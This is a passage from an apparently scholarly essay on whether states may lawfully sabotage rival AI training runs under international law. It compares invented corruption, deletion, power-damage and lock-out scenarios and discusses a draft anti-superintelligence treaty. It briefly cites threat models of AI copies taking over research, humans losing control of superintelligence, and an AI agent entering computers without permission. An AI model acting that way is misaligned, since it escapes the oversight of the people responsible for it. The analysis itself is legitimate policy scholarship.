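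The paper sets out an escalation ladder that begins with spying. The second step is covert sabotage, similar to Stuxnet in the paper's view, which leaves the finished model disappointing without revealing why. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants. The fourth is physical attacks, which the paper considers "likely unnecessary", and the last is threats against things unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, states would make the ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Inspectors could then distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

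MAIM is a theory about how states will behave, and it fits badly with the law of countermeasures. Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". An honest belief does not justify a countermeasure, and much of the sabotage that MAIM predicts would not be a response to a prior breach.

Sabotage also has strategic problems. States would need to agree roughly on which projects are intolerable and know how far their rivals have progressed. The paper lists defining these thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no simple solution. A government that overestimates its rival's progress may sabotage a harmless run.

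The paper is also inconsistent about secrecy. When it discusses attacks on infrastructure, it warns that hard-to-trace cyberattacks raise the risk of escalation between great powers, yet it counts the lack of visible traces as an advantage of the sabotage it recommends, because the saboteur can disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". The fallout stays minimal only until the rival discovers the sabotage, which could happen during another crisis.

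Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that the alternatives are worse. They think that a voluntary halt would fail because nobody could verify it, and that a national project to win the race would invite attack. They may be right, but sabotage does not become lawful because other policies would fail.

### Whether sabotage needs an excuse at all

A state needs the countermeasures defence only if its sabotage would otherwise break a rule. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider possible operations against Chinese AI data in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases the research is not an unlawful intervention in American affairs. If it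 were, the United States might be able to take countermeasures.

Corn and Jensen then ask whether corrupting the data would break any rule. They think it would rarely amount to force. The harder question is whether it would be a prohibited intervention, that is, coercion of another state in matters that international law leaves it free to decide. They say this depends mainly on the intended result. An operation meant to dictate China's choices, or to take a protected choice away from it, could be coercive. A narrower operation might not be, and then the United States would need no legal excuse for it. They say they are not recommending any of these operations.

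States have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. In 1916 German agents blew up about two million tons of war supplies in New York harbour, while the United States was still neutral. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly passed the Soviet Union tampered software that led to a pipeline disaster. These episodes show that states do such things, but they are poor evidence that states consider them lawful, because the saboteurs did not openly defend them as a legal right.

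The argument is also weaker for MAIM than for a limited attempt to slow a competitor. A government that disables a project to make its rival give up superintelligence is trying to take that decision away from the rival, which is close to the coercion that Corn and Jensen describe.

Other lawyers would say that the sabotage also violates the rival's sovereignty, as Roscini did about Stuxnet. The French and Dutch governments treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break by computer, even if it uses no force and coerces nobody. Since Jeremy Wright's speech in 2018, the British government has denied that any such separate rule exists for cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that an operation causing physical damage on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, but it reports no consensus on operations that only alter or delete data.

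Corn and Jensen's book chapter, summarised in the Lieber Institute post, covers sovereignty, and its abstract still concludes that precise tools might cross no legal threshold. But few governments have openly sided with Britain, so a saboteur that relied on having broken no rule would be taking a considerable risk and would probably want a countermeasures defence in reserve.

### An invented example

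Suppose two states have agreed by treaty not to train AI models above a certain size. One of them starts a training run for a model over the limit. The run should take 100 days and cost $5 million a day, or $500 million in total. The other state finds out, demands on day 10 that its rival stop, and is refused. No such treaty exists, and all the figures are invented. The example includes a treaty so that the injured state has a clear breach of an obligation owed directly to it, which a real government would probably lack.

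This section also assumes that the data centre is on the rival's own territory, but the rival might instead rent chips in a third country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sabotaging rented chips might also breach an obligation to the country hosting them, and a countermeasure against the rival would not excuse that breach.

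The table compares four operations by their effects. Each extra day costs the rival $5 million, even when the chips are idle, because most of the money goes on hardware and buildings. The figures exclude the value of finishing before a competitor. They also don't show whether an operation is proportionate, which depends on how one measures the injury it responds to.

| | Hidden corruption | Deletion | Damaged power equipment | Acknowledged lock-out |
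|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model is corrupt from day 30, and engineers discover this on day 100 | The weights and every checkpoint disappear on day 80 | The site closes on day 80 for six months, but the checkpoints survive | The site closes on day 80 for 14 days, or until the rival complies |
| Days lost | 70 | 80 | About 180 | 14 at most |
| Money lost | $350 million | $400 million | $900 million, plus repairs | $70 million at most |
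| Use of force? | Unlikely | Unclear | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Prior demand | Made on day 10 | Made on day 10 | Made on day 10 | Made on day 10 |
| Notice | Would defeat the operation | Would let the rival save copies | Cannot make force lawful | Possible without revealing the method |
| Urgency | Very hard to claim | Hard to claim with 20 days left | Cannot make force lawful | Possible late in the run |
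| Inducement | None while hidden | Weak, because the rival cannot regain the model | Weak, because complying does not reopen the site | Yes |
| Reversibility | Only from a clean checkpoint | Only if a copy survives | By slow repairs | Yes, apart from lost time |
| Termination | Requires telling the rival | Nothing left to end | Not in the saboteur's power | The saboteur restores access |

The result for the demand is the same in all four columns because a state can complain about a run without revealing what it might do next. The operations differ most on inducement and termination, which both depend on whether the rival can get something back by complying.

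### Hidden corruption

The rival's loss from hidden corruption depends on when its engineers notice it. In the example, they discover it when the run ends, go back to the last clean checkpoint, from day 30, and repeat 70 days of work. If they cannot tell when the corruption began, they may have to repeat all 100 days at a cost of $500 million. If they never discover it, the run finishes on time and the rival has paid $500 million for a worse model than it should have got.

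As with Stuxnet, sabotage can't induce a state to change its conduct if the state mistakes the damage for bad luck. The problem may be worse with training runs. The engineers at Natanz could see that their centrifuges were broken, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so nobody might realize that a disappointing model had been damaged.

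Termination is a less discussed problem. Suppose the rival gives in on day 60 and stops the run, but still wants to use its checkpoints for something the treaty allows. The saboteur can stop interfering, but the checkpoints saved from day 30 onwards remain corrupt, and the rival does not know it. To end the effects of its countermeasure, the saboteur would have to tell the rival which checkpoints are bad, and so admit the sabotage. If it keeps quiet, the rival continues to suffer the damage after complying.

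The corruption might make the model less reliable as well as less capable, so a state that acted because it feared dangerous AI could end up creating it. A rival that did not know about the corruption could use the model in a hospital or a power company, and people with no part in the dispute could get hurt.

### Deletion and surviving checkpoints

If the saboteur deletes everything on day 80, the rival has to start again and finishes on day 180. It has spent $400 million on work that no longer exists. If one checkpoint survives, perhaps on a disconnected machine, the loss can be far smaller:

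| Latest surviving checkpoint | Days to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $400 million |
| Day 40 | 40 | $200 million |
| Day 66 | 14 | $70 million |
| Day 79 | 1 | $5 million |

Deletion sets the rival back as much as the full lock-out if its latest copy is from day 66, but only slightly if it has a copy from the day before the deletion. Whether deletion is reversible therefore depends on what the rival has saved, unless one takes the view that only the suspended legal obligation has to be reversible.

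The saboteur may not know whether the rival can recover. Suppose it tries to destroy every copy but misses one, and the rival recovers within days. That recovery does little to help the saboteur's legal case, because Article 49(3) concerns how a state takes a countermeasure, and this state tried to make recovery impossible. It would have a much better argument if it had deliberately spared a recent checkpoint.

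The saboteur could also keep a copy of the model and offer to return it once the rival complied. The deletion would then resemble a seizure, which a state can reverse. But the rival would have to trust that nobody had altered the copy, and the saboteur would meanwhile have a valuable model that it had not paid for. A tribunal might suspect that the saboteur had wanted the model all along.

A bolder defence is that the rival had no right to the model in the first place. If the treaty required the rival to destroy anything it trained unlawfully, deletion would give the injured state only what it was owed. This argument for securing compliance by direct action is more persuasive here than it was for Iran's centrifuges, because the rival would have had to delete the weights anyway. But it depends on the injured state being right about the breach. The weights and checkpoints are probably the best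 evidence of how large the run was, so a state that destroys them may be unable to prove its case, and if it was mistaken, it cannot undo the damage.

Deletion may also count as force. The fact that it breaks no equipment suggests otherwise, but a tribunal that gave weight to economic effects might hesitate to rule that a sudden loss of $400 million involved no force.

### Damage to power equipment

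Closing the site for six months costs the rival about $900 million before repairs, almost twice the budget of the whole run. But the rival loses none of its work, because the checkpoints survive and the run can continue from day 80 once the power is back.

Whether sabotage counts as force probably doesn't depend on the method. The Hendrycks paper ranks a cyberattack on a power plant below a physical attack, but many lawyers look to the physical damage, as they did with Stuxnet, and a transformer can be destroyed by code as well as by a bomb. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 were open and forcible, so they raise questions about self-defence and the ban on force but have little bearing on countermeasures.

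Even if the damage did not count as force, the operation would fail the termination requirement. If the rival complied a week after the site closed, the saboteur could not reopen it, and the rival would wait another 25 weeks for repairs. The repairs may take longer than six months, since some transformers take years to replace, according to the paper.

The rival could move its checkpoints to another data centre, if it has one with enough chips, and resume the run within weeks. The injured state would then have caused the most expensive damage of the four methods without stopping the run.

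### An acknowledged lock-out

In the fourth operation, the injured state locks the rival out of its own machines on day 80 and announces this at once. It names the treaty, explains that access will return when the rival stops the run, and promises to end the lock-out after 14 days in any case. If the rival does not stop the run, it loses $70 million and finishes on day 114. If it complies on day five of the lock-out, it loses five days and $25 million, and gets its chips back for any work the treaty allows.

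The rival therefore has a reason to comply and knows how. The injured state can end the measure whenever it likes, and afterwards the data and equipment are as they were, although the lost time can't be recovered.

The injured state could also meet the notice requirement by announcing on day 70 that it has decided to take countermeasures and is willing to talk, without mentioning computers. Read literally, Article 52(1)(b) requires no more than that. The rival might guess what was coming and strengthen its security, and the lock-out might then fail. A state that waited until day 80 to announce anything would need the exception for urgency, or the wider exceptions that Britain, Israel, Norway and Costa Rica claim.

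The main weakness of a 14-day lock-out is that the rival may wait it out. Two weeks is a short delay in a run of more than three months, and $70 million may seem a fair price for a model that the rival badly wants. The injured state could put more pressure on the rival by dropping the time limit, since a countermeasure needs no fixed end date. But the limit also caps the harm if the injured state is wrong about the breach.

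A lock-out also raises practical doubts. The rival's engineers would start trying to regain control within minutes. They could not easily tell whether the intruder could also delete the model, and their government might not believe a promise not to. The injured state would also have to be sure that the lock-out could not accidentally destroy the checkpoints. If it did, the state would have to defend the operation as a deletion.

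The example ladder in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper contains no temporary lock-out of this kind. The nearest thing they suggest is a joint off-switch that states would set up together. A state that had agreed to the switch could not complain when its partners used it as agreed, so they would not need to justify using it as a countermeasure.

### A run that is nearly finished

On day 80 the rival has 20 days of training left, which is enough time for the injured state to send a notice and wait for a reply. The state has already been complaining for 70 days. If it does nothing more until day 97 and then declares an emergency, a tribunal would probably ask what it had been doing since day 10. The state would have a better answer if it had only just learned of the run.

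Developers also normally test a finished model before they release it, so day 100 may not be a real deadline if the injured state is worried mainly about release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for such testing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

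Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about what a developer might do with a finished model in private. They describe thousands of copies of an AI system taking over AI research and producing better systems faster than people can follow. If the rival planned to start that process on day 101, a state that waited for the release would act too late. This is the most convincing case for urgency, but the injured state would need evidence of the plan, and would probably have to get it by spying.

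Urgency would justify some of the four operations better than others. A lock-out that begins on day 97 extends the remaining time from three days to 17, which gives the two governments time to talk. Hidden corruption takes weeks to have much effect, so a state that chooses it cannot easily claim that it had no time to give notice. Deletion works immediately but leaves the two governments little to talk about.

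### Whether a published threat counts as notice

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if each side's readiness to sabotage is "common knowledge". A saboteur might therefore argue that it did not need to warn its rival, because everyone already knew what would happen.

A paper by three private individuals does not give notice on behalf of any government. But if a government adopted the idea and announced that it would disable any training run above a certain size, a rival that had read the announcement would know the risk and could reconsider. This gives some force to the argument that such an announcement serves as notice.

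Article 52(1)(b) refers to a decision to take countermeasures, which a state can properly make only after a breach. The rival cannot tell from a standing threat made years earlier whether the other government has noticed this run, thinks it unlawful, or means to do anything about it. The American order against Air France in 1978 left no such doubt. A general threat is also not a demand for compliance, because it warns other states against committing a breach rather than calling on one state to end a breach it has already committed.

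A state could fix this with a single message saying that its policy now applies to a particular run. Governments can be this specific when they want to be. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Governments use the word "countermeasures" loosely, and restricting chip exports may well be lawful, but the Americans at least knew which of their actions China was complaining about.

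Publishing the whole escalation ladder carries a legal risk, because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as the use of force. A government that threatened to bomb data centres might break the law before it interfered with any training run.

A public threat of hidden sabotage could also lead a rival to retaliate for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be known so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. But a rival that knows about the threat and then gets a disappointing model cannot tell whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary failure.

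### The US–China incident channel

A state that wants to make a demand needs somewhere to send it, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced what might look like a suitable route. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. The American text refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

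The White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Analysts expect the channel to deal mostly with accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. He thinks both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. A training run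 going to plan fits none of these descriptions, even if it breaks a treaty.

Little has become public since. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent did not mention the incident channel in the post-summit remarks that AsiaOne reported, and it is unclear whether the channel is working yet.

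Even a working incident channel would do little to help a state meet the legal requirement to make a demand. Any message that reaches the other government meets it, and an embassy can deliver one in an afternoon. A formal note also leaves a clear record, which the injured state may need later before a tribunal. Sending accusations through the incident channel could do harm if the other side came to see it as a place for legal complaints and stopped answering.

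The channel would be more useful when a countermeasure begins. A government that finds strangers in control of a major data centre may think a war is starting. Within minutes, the state responsible could use the channel to identify itself, explain that the operation affected only one site, and state what would end it. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, who could check some of those claims quickly. For an acknowledged lock-out, this might lead to a legal dispute instead of a military response.

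The same channel would cause problems for a state that had chosen hidden corruption. If its rival called to ask whether it knew anything about a failed training run, it would have to confess, refuse to answer or lie. If the rival later discovered a lie, it would have good reason to doubt the next message, including one about a real accident.

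## Proportionality when the injury is a possible future catastrophe

Sabotage in the invented example would cost the rival from $70 million for a full lock-out to more than $900 million for damaged power equipment. Under Article 51, whether that is proportionate depends on "the injury suffered" by the state taking the countermeasure. But a government that sabotages a run because it fears a catastrophe has not suffered that catastrophe. If a tribunal ignores the feared harm, the injury may be little more than a broken promise, but if it counts that harm in full, almost any response will seem small by comparison.

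### Why a state must wait for a breach

A state cannot take countermeasures against a breach that it merely expects, because the other state has nothing yet to stop or repair. Waiting for a breach also gives a tribunal facts it can check, such as whether a rival started an oversized training run or turned inspectors away. It could not check whether an unfinished model would have killed anyone. If fear were enough, two states in a race could each sabotage the other in good faith.

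In some countries, if a builder announces in March that he will not do a job due in June, the customer can end the contract and sue at once. The International Law Commission noted in its commentary on Article 14 that there appears to be no equivalent in international law. The closest rule is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which treats repudiating a treaty as a material breach, and a state can repudiate a treaty before it has to do anything under it. If a rival publicly renounced a treaty limit on training runs, the other party could suspend or terminate the treaty and start large runs of its own, but ending the treaty would not by itself entitle that party to break into the rival's data centre.

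Article 15 does not let a state treat the rival's chip purchases, building work and training as one long breach that has already begun. The article covers composite breaches, such as genocide and apartheid, but the ILC limits it to rules that define the wrong as a series of acts. No rule defines the steps towards a superintelligent model in that way. Even a composite breach occurs only once the responsible state has done enough to complete the wrong.

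Some rules prohibit an early step towards a harm in its own right. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, and the Genocide Convention prohibits incitement and attempts. A state that responds to such a step is responding to a breach that has already occurred, even if the worst harm is still to come.

### Duties to prevent harm

A state that fears a catastrophe could therefore look for a duty that its rival has already broken by failing to guard against the danger. This is difficult because, under Article 14(3), a state with a duty to prevent an event breaches that duty "when the event occurs". In the ILC's example, the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter were already damaging land in the United States, and the breach lasted as long as the pollution.

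Under the same rule, a state would break a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe only when the catastrophe began, which might be too late for a countermeasure to achieve anything. The ILC similarly notes that a duty to keep certain information from being published may lose its whole purpose once the information is out. The same could be true of a duty to keep a dangerous model's weights from leaking.

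But a state may also have a duty to take precautions, which it breaches as soon as it fails to take them. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) gives this argument some support. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, states must act with due diligence and adopt measures that "reduce the risk of significant harm occurring". A government that adopted no such measures could be in breach before any particular flood or drought occurred.

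This is compatible with Article 14(3). The ILC says that duties of prevention usually require a state to make its best efforts, without requiring it to guarantee that the event will never happen. When a breach occurs depends on whether the rule concerns the event or the precautions.

The judges' reasoning about the climate does not extend easily to AI. They were discussing greenhouse gases and the environment, on which governments have negotiated for decades. ASIL (the American Society of International Law) notes that some of the duties they identified come from the Paris Agreement. AI has no comparable treaty. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that due diligence should become a continuous duty to anticipate risks, with compulsory risk assessments for high-impact AI systems. He writes that the duty "must be reformulated", which implies that present law does not go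 that far.

Even if a court accepted such a duty, the rival's breach would be its failure to take precautions. The other state's injury would be its exposure to a risk that the rival should have reduced, not the catastrophe itself. A commensurate response would therefore press the rival to carry out the missing assessment or adopt the missing safeguards. The breach might grow more serious each week the rival continued without them, but it would still be a failure to take precautions.

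Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, every state could complain about a reckless project. But to respond with countermeasures, a state that the breach had not specifically injured would still have to rely on the disputed right to take collective countermeasures.

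### Survival as a right in question

Article 51 also takes into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved, so a state could argue that no breach is graver than one that endangers everybody's survival, and that no right matters more than survival. The ILC's commentary in *Countermeasures* supports this argument because it considers the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects. A limit on training runs that exists to prevent mass deaths protects something more important than a rule about flight schedules does, and a tribunal should give that some weight.

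But the injury remains the main standard of comparison. The gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question can make the injury more or less serious. If they could replace it, a state that had suffered almost no injury could still take drastic measures.

If survival counts in the comparison, it is likely to count on both sides. The rival could argue that it needs the model for its own survival, perhaps because it expects an enemy to build one first. Other countries might fear a war over the sabotage more than they fear the model.

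A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* quotes the International Court of Justice's description of climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions". If a threat to survival could justify any response, a low-lying island state could shut down a large emitter's power stations. It would have a better case than a state that feared an unfinished AI model, because the seas are already rising. Even so, it is hard to imagine a tribunal approving the shutdown as a proportionate countermeasure.

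### What it takes to make a rival comply

Chatham House says that Denmark and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* seem, at least for cyber operations, to share the American, Irish and Japanese view that the need to induce compliance should count when judging proportionality. Austria has suggested that necessity, not proportionality, should be the "true criterion", to keep countermeasures from becoming punitive.

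On this view, a response may be more serious than the breach if nothing milder would work. A government that thinks its survival depends on building superintelligence first might ignore an asset freeze, a trade ban and a two-week lock-out. As each measure failed, the injured state could claim that it needed something harsher, so the damage it could lawfully do would increase with its rival's determination.

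The ILC kept proportionality as a separate limit, and Chatham House adds that necessity concerns whether to take countermeasures at all, not how severe they may be. This slightly overstates the separation, since Chatham House also accepts that necessity affects the choice of means.

Necessity is more useful as an additional limit than as a replacement for proportionality. A state that could end the breach by suspending chip deliveries would have no need to delete the rival's model, even if deletion was commensurate with the injury. This additional limit restrains the injured state, as Austria seems to want. Replacing proportionality with necessity removes the upper limit on the response in the cases where the two governments are most likely to escalate.

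The argument also justifies less than a frightened government might hope, because proportionality depends on what is needed to make the rival obey the rule it broke. If the rival broke a duty to admit inspectors, a tribunal would ask what it takes to get the inspectors in, which might be far less than it takes to prevent a catastrophe.

### Multiplying the harm by its probability

Suppose a tribunal did count the feared catastrophe but discounted it for uncertainty. The usual method is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability, which gives the expected harm. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 has an expected harm of $10. The table applies this method to three invented disasters, the largest of which would cost $100 trillion, very roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

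| Loss if the disaster happens | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of 1 in 100 | Chance of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

The expected harm is $100 million for the smallest loss and lowest probability in the table. In the training-run example, that would justify the $70 million lock-out but not the $400 million deletion. Every other combination gives an expected harm of at least $1 billion, which is more than any of the four operations would cost unless the repairs to the power equipment are very expensive.

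If the loss were $100 trillion, deletion would pass the test even at a one-in-250,000 chance of disaster, which nobody can reliably distinguish from zero. The problem is worse with human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so by this arithmetic a response that killed a million people would be proportionate. Article 50 would still prohibit that response, but the proportionality rule would no longer limit anything.

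A more careful calculation would count only the risk that the sabotage removes. Suppose the chance of a $100 trillion disaster is one in 1,000, and deleting the model removes a hundredth of that chance, because the rival can retrain it and others may build something similar. The expected benefit is still $1 billion, two and a half times what the deletion costs the rival.

The calculation should also include the harm that sabotage might cause. If deletion had a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a war that cost $100 trillion, the expected cost of the war would also be $1 billion, which would cancel the benefit. The answer depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either. A government that wanted to go ahead could probably choose estimates in good faith that justified doing so.

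A defender of sabotage could reply that the results are large because the danger is large, and that it would be absurd to accept a catastrophe for the sake of proportion. This is hard to dismiss as a moral argument. But proportionality is supposed to restrain a state that is judging its own case, and it can't do that if the state can pass the test by imagining a worse disaster. The plea of necessity is better suited to future harm, though Hungary's failure in the Danube case suggests that it is hard to use.

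### Responding to a refused inspection

The injured state can avoid these problems by measuring its response against what the rival has actually done. Suppose the treaty in the example also allowed inspectors to spend five days at the data centre during any large run, and the rival turned them away. The injured state has lost information it was entitled to under the treaty, and with it the chance to check whether the run was safe.

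The injured country could refuse to admit the rival's inspectors to its own data centres until the rival complied. This would closely match the breach, but would be a poor choice if both countries depended on inspections for their safety. The injured country could also withhold chips or payments that it owed the rival.

A lock-out lasting as long as the refusal would be harsher, at $5 million a day, but the rival could end it by letting the inspectors in. Deleting the model would destroy what they had come to examine.

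The possible catastrophe still matters because it is the reason for having inspections. Refusing inspectors is more serious at a site that trains the most powerful models than at one that runs a shopping service, and more serious again if there is evidence that the training run is dangerous. A tribunal could consider the probable consequences of the refusal, as Paul Reuter wanted to do with questions of principle in the Air Services case. The danger would then justify a somewhat stronger response, but not an unlimited one.

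The drawback is that the injured state may act lawfully and still fail, because the rival may accept the losses, keep the inspectors out and finish the run. The injured state might then turn to the Security Council, or to self-defence if it faced an armed attack.

### How far the estimates differ

Specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and even about which catastrophe to worry about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, is near the pessimistic end. Barnett and Scher expect that if companies build superintelligence soon, people will lose control of it by default, and they think this would probably lead to human extinction. They give no figure, but a default outcome is presumably more likely than not, which would be at least five times the highest probability in the table.

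In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a different danger, that the United States might use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They say it is "not at all clear" that AI could give any country such a decisive advantage, and they cite forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks it unlikely. But they warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they believed in the threat, even wrongly.

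To estimate this danger, a rival government would have to judge whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage in this way. Two officials could both sound reasonable and still reach very different estimates. If one gives each condition a one in five chance, assuming the earlier ones are met, the combined chance is just under 1 per cent. If the other gives each an even chance, it is 12.5 per cent, about sixteen times as high.

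The last of the three judgements concerns intentions, which a government can try to influence without sabotage. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals, for example by publicly promising to respect their sovereignty. They admit that such promises might not survive a change of leaders or the temptation of overwhelming power. Still, a rival could ask for these promises before deciding that the danger justified an attack.

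### What a delay is worth

The benefit of sabotage is also uncertain. In one simulation of military strikes on AI hardware in the United States and China, the attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence, when the danger might be easiest to see, delayed it by no more than three years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and the target country could recover much of the lost time by giving most of its surviving chips to its leading project.

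Such strikes would be a use of force, so no state could defend them as countermeasures. Sabotage below that threshold would probably gain much less time. Deleting the model in the example sets the rival back 80 days.

A delay prevents a catastrophe only if people use the time well. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research before anyone can safely resume building the most advanced systems, so they want an international agreement to halt the work. They also consider a world in which countries threaten sabotage to hold back each other's AI, and they rate the risk of war in that world as high. A reader can therefore accept their view of the danger without accepting that sabotage is a good response to it.

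### Who pays for a mistaken estimate

If the saboteur overestimates the risk, the rival loses money and time on a project that would have been harmless. The sabotage also harms hospitals, companies and other countries that would have used the model, though they had no part in the dispute.

The law is meant to shift some of that burden to the saboteur. According to CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the injured state has to prove that it met the conditions for a countermeasure, though how much proof it needs is unsettled. If the damage was disproportionate, the state is responsible for the consequences. Chatham House says a tribunal should consider the state's circumstances when it acted. A careful estimate that later proved wrong might therefore still help the state's defence, but not if the state was wrong about whether there was a breach.

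The best argument for letting a state act on a small probability is that if it underestimates the risk and holds back, everyone may suffer harm that no tribunal could repair. But sabotage could start a war, and that harm could also be beyond repair. Whether the state acts or holds back, its government would be deciding, on its own estimate, what risk everyone else had to bear.

A government that really believed in an expected harm of $100 billion could delete the model openly, admit that it had broken the law and pay the rival $400 million in compensation. It might also face retaliation, but the payment would be small compared with the harm it expected to prevent. A secret saboteur pays nothing unless someone identifies it, so it has less reason to check its estimate before it acts.

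## A draft treaty that would permit sabotage under conditions

The law of countermeasures lets a state respond to a breach, but not to a catastrophe it only expects. States could agree on different rules by treaty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has drafted such a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban artificial superintelligence and let any party sabotage, or even bomb, a project that defied the ban. A party that did so would have to explain its action publicly but could decide for itself when to act.

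### The draft and its later versions

MIRI published the draft in 2025 alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Aaron Scher presented it that August as work with his MIRI colleagues, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* No state has adopted the draft. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

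The ban works mainly by limiting the size of training runs. No party may use more than a trillion trillion calculations to train a model, and parties must report any run above a hundredth of that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the limit in training. An unauthorised run over the limit counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Parties must also move any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site.

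*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised the draft that November. It barely changed the article on sabotage but replaced the council that oversees it. The first draft's council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. The revised council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree.

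Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, and still said that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it. It suggests that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is roughly this kind of step.

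### What Article XII permits

*Article XII* lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. The article doesn't define credible evidence or name anyone to assess it. Unlike the law of countermeasures, it seems to excuse a reasonable mistake about whether a violation occurred.

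A party should normally try milder measures first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily leave the rule with little effect, because the same article gives the speed of the threat as the reason for acting early. A state that discovered an unlawful training run could almost always call the situation time-sensitive.

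The permitted means include computer sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, so all four operations in the invented example could qualify, including the one that wrecks the power equipment. However, the action must be "necessary and proportionate", so a state that could stop the run with a lock-out would struggle to justify deleting the model. The state must also limit harm to civilians, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

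The state must issue a public statement about each action, at the start or "as soon as security permits". The statement must include the action's protective purpose, the activities and assets targeted, the conditions for stopping, and a promise to stop once the target meets them.

The state must stop as soon as the treaty's technical agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. It must also stop if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or if the state itself concludes that the threat has passed.

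The council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the state responsible, make that state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. The listed remedies do not include compensation for the target. Parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions, which leaves the target to judge, before any review, whether the attack on it was measured.

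### Comparison with Articles 49 to 53

| | ILC Articles 49 to 53 | Draft treaty, Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach that has occurred | Credible evidence of a violation, under way or imminent |
| Who may act | The injured state; others disputed | Any party |
| Target | The state responsible for the breach | Any state or group, party or not |
| Purpose | Inducing compliance | Preventing superintelligence |
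| Force | Prohibited (Article 50) | Permitted as a last resort |
| Demand | Required, even in urgent cases | Not required |
| Notice | In advance, unless urgent | Public statement at the start or as soon as security permits |
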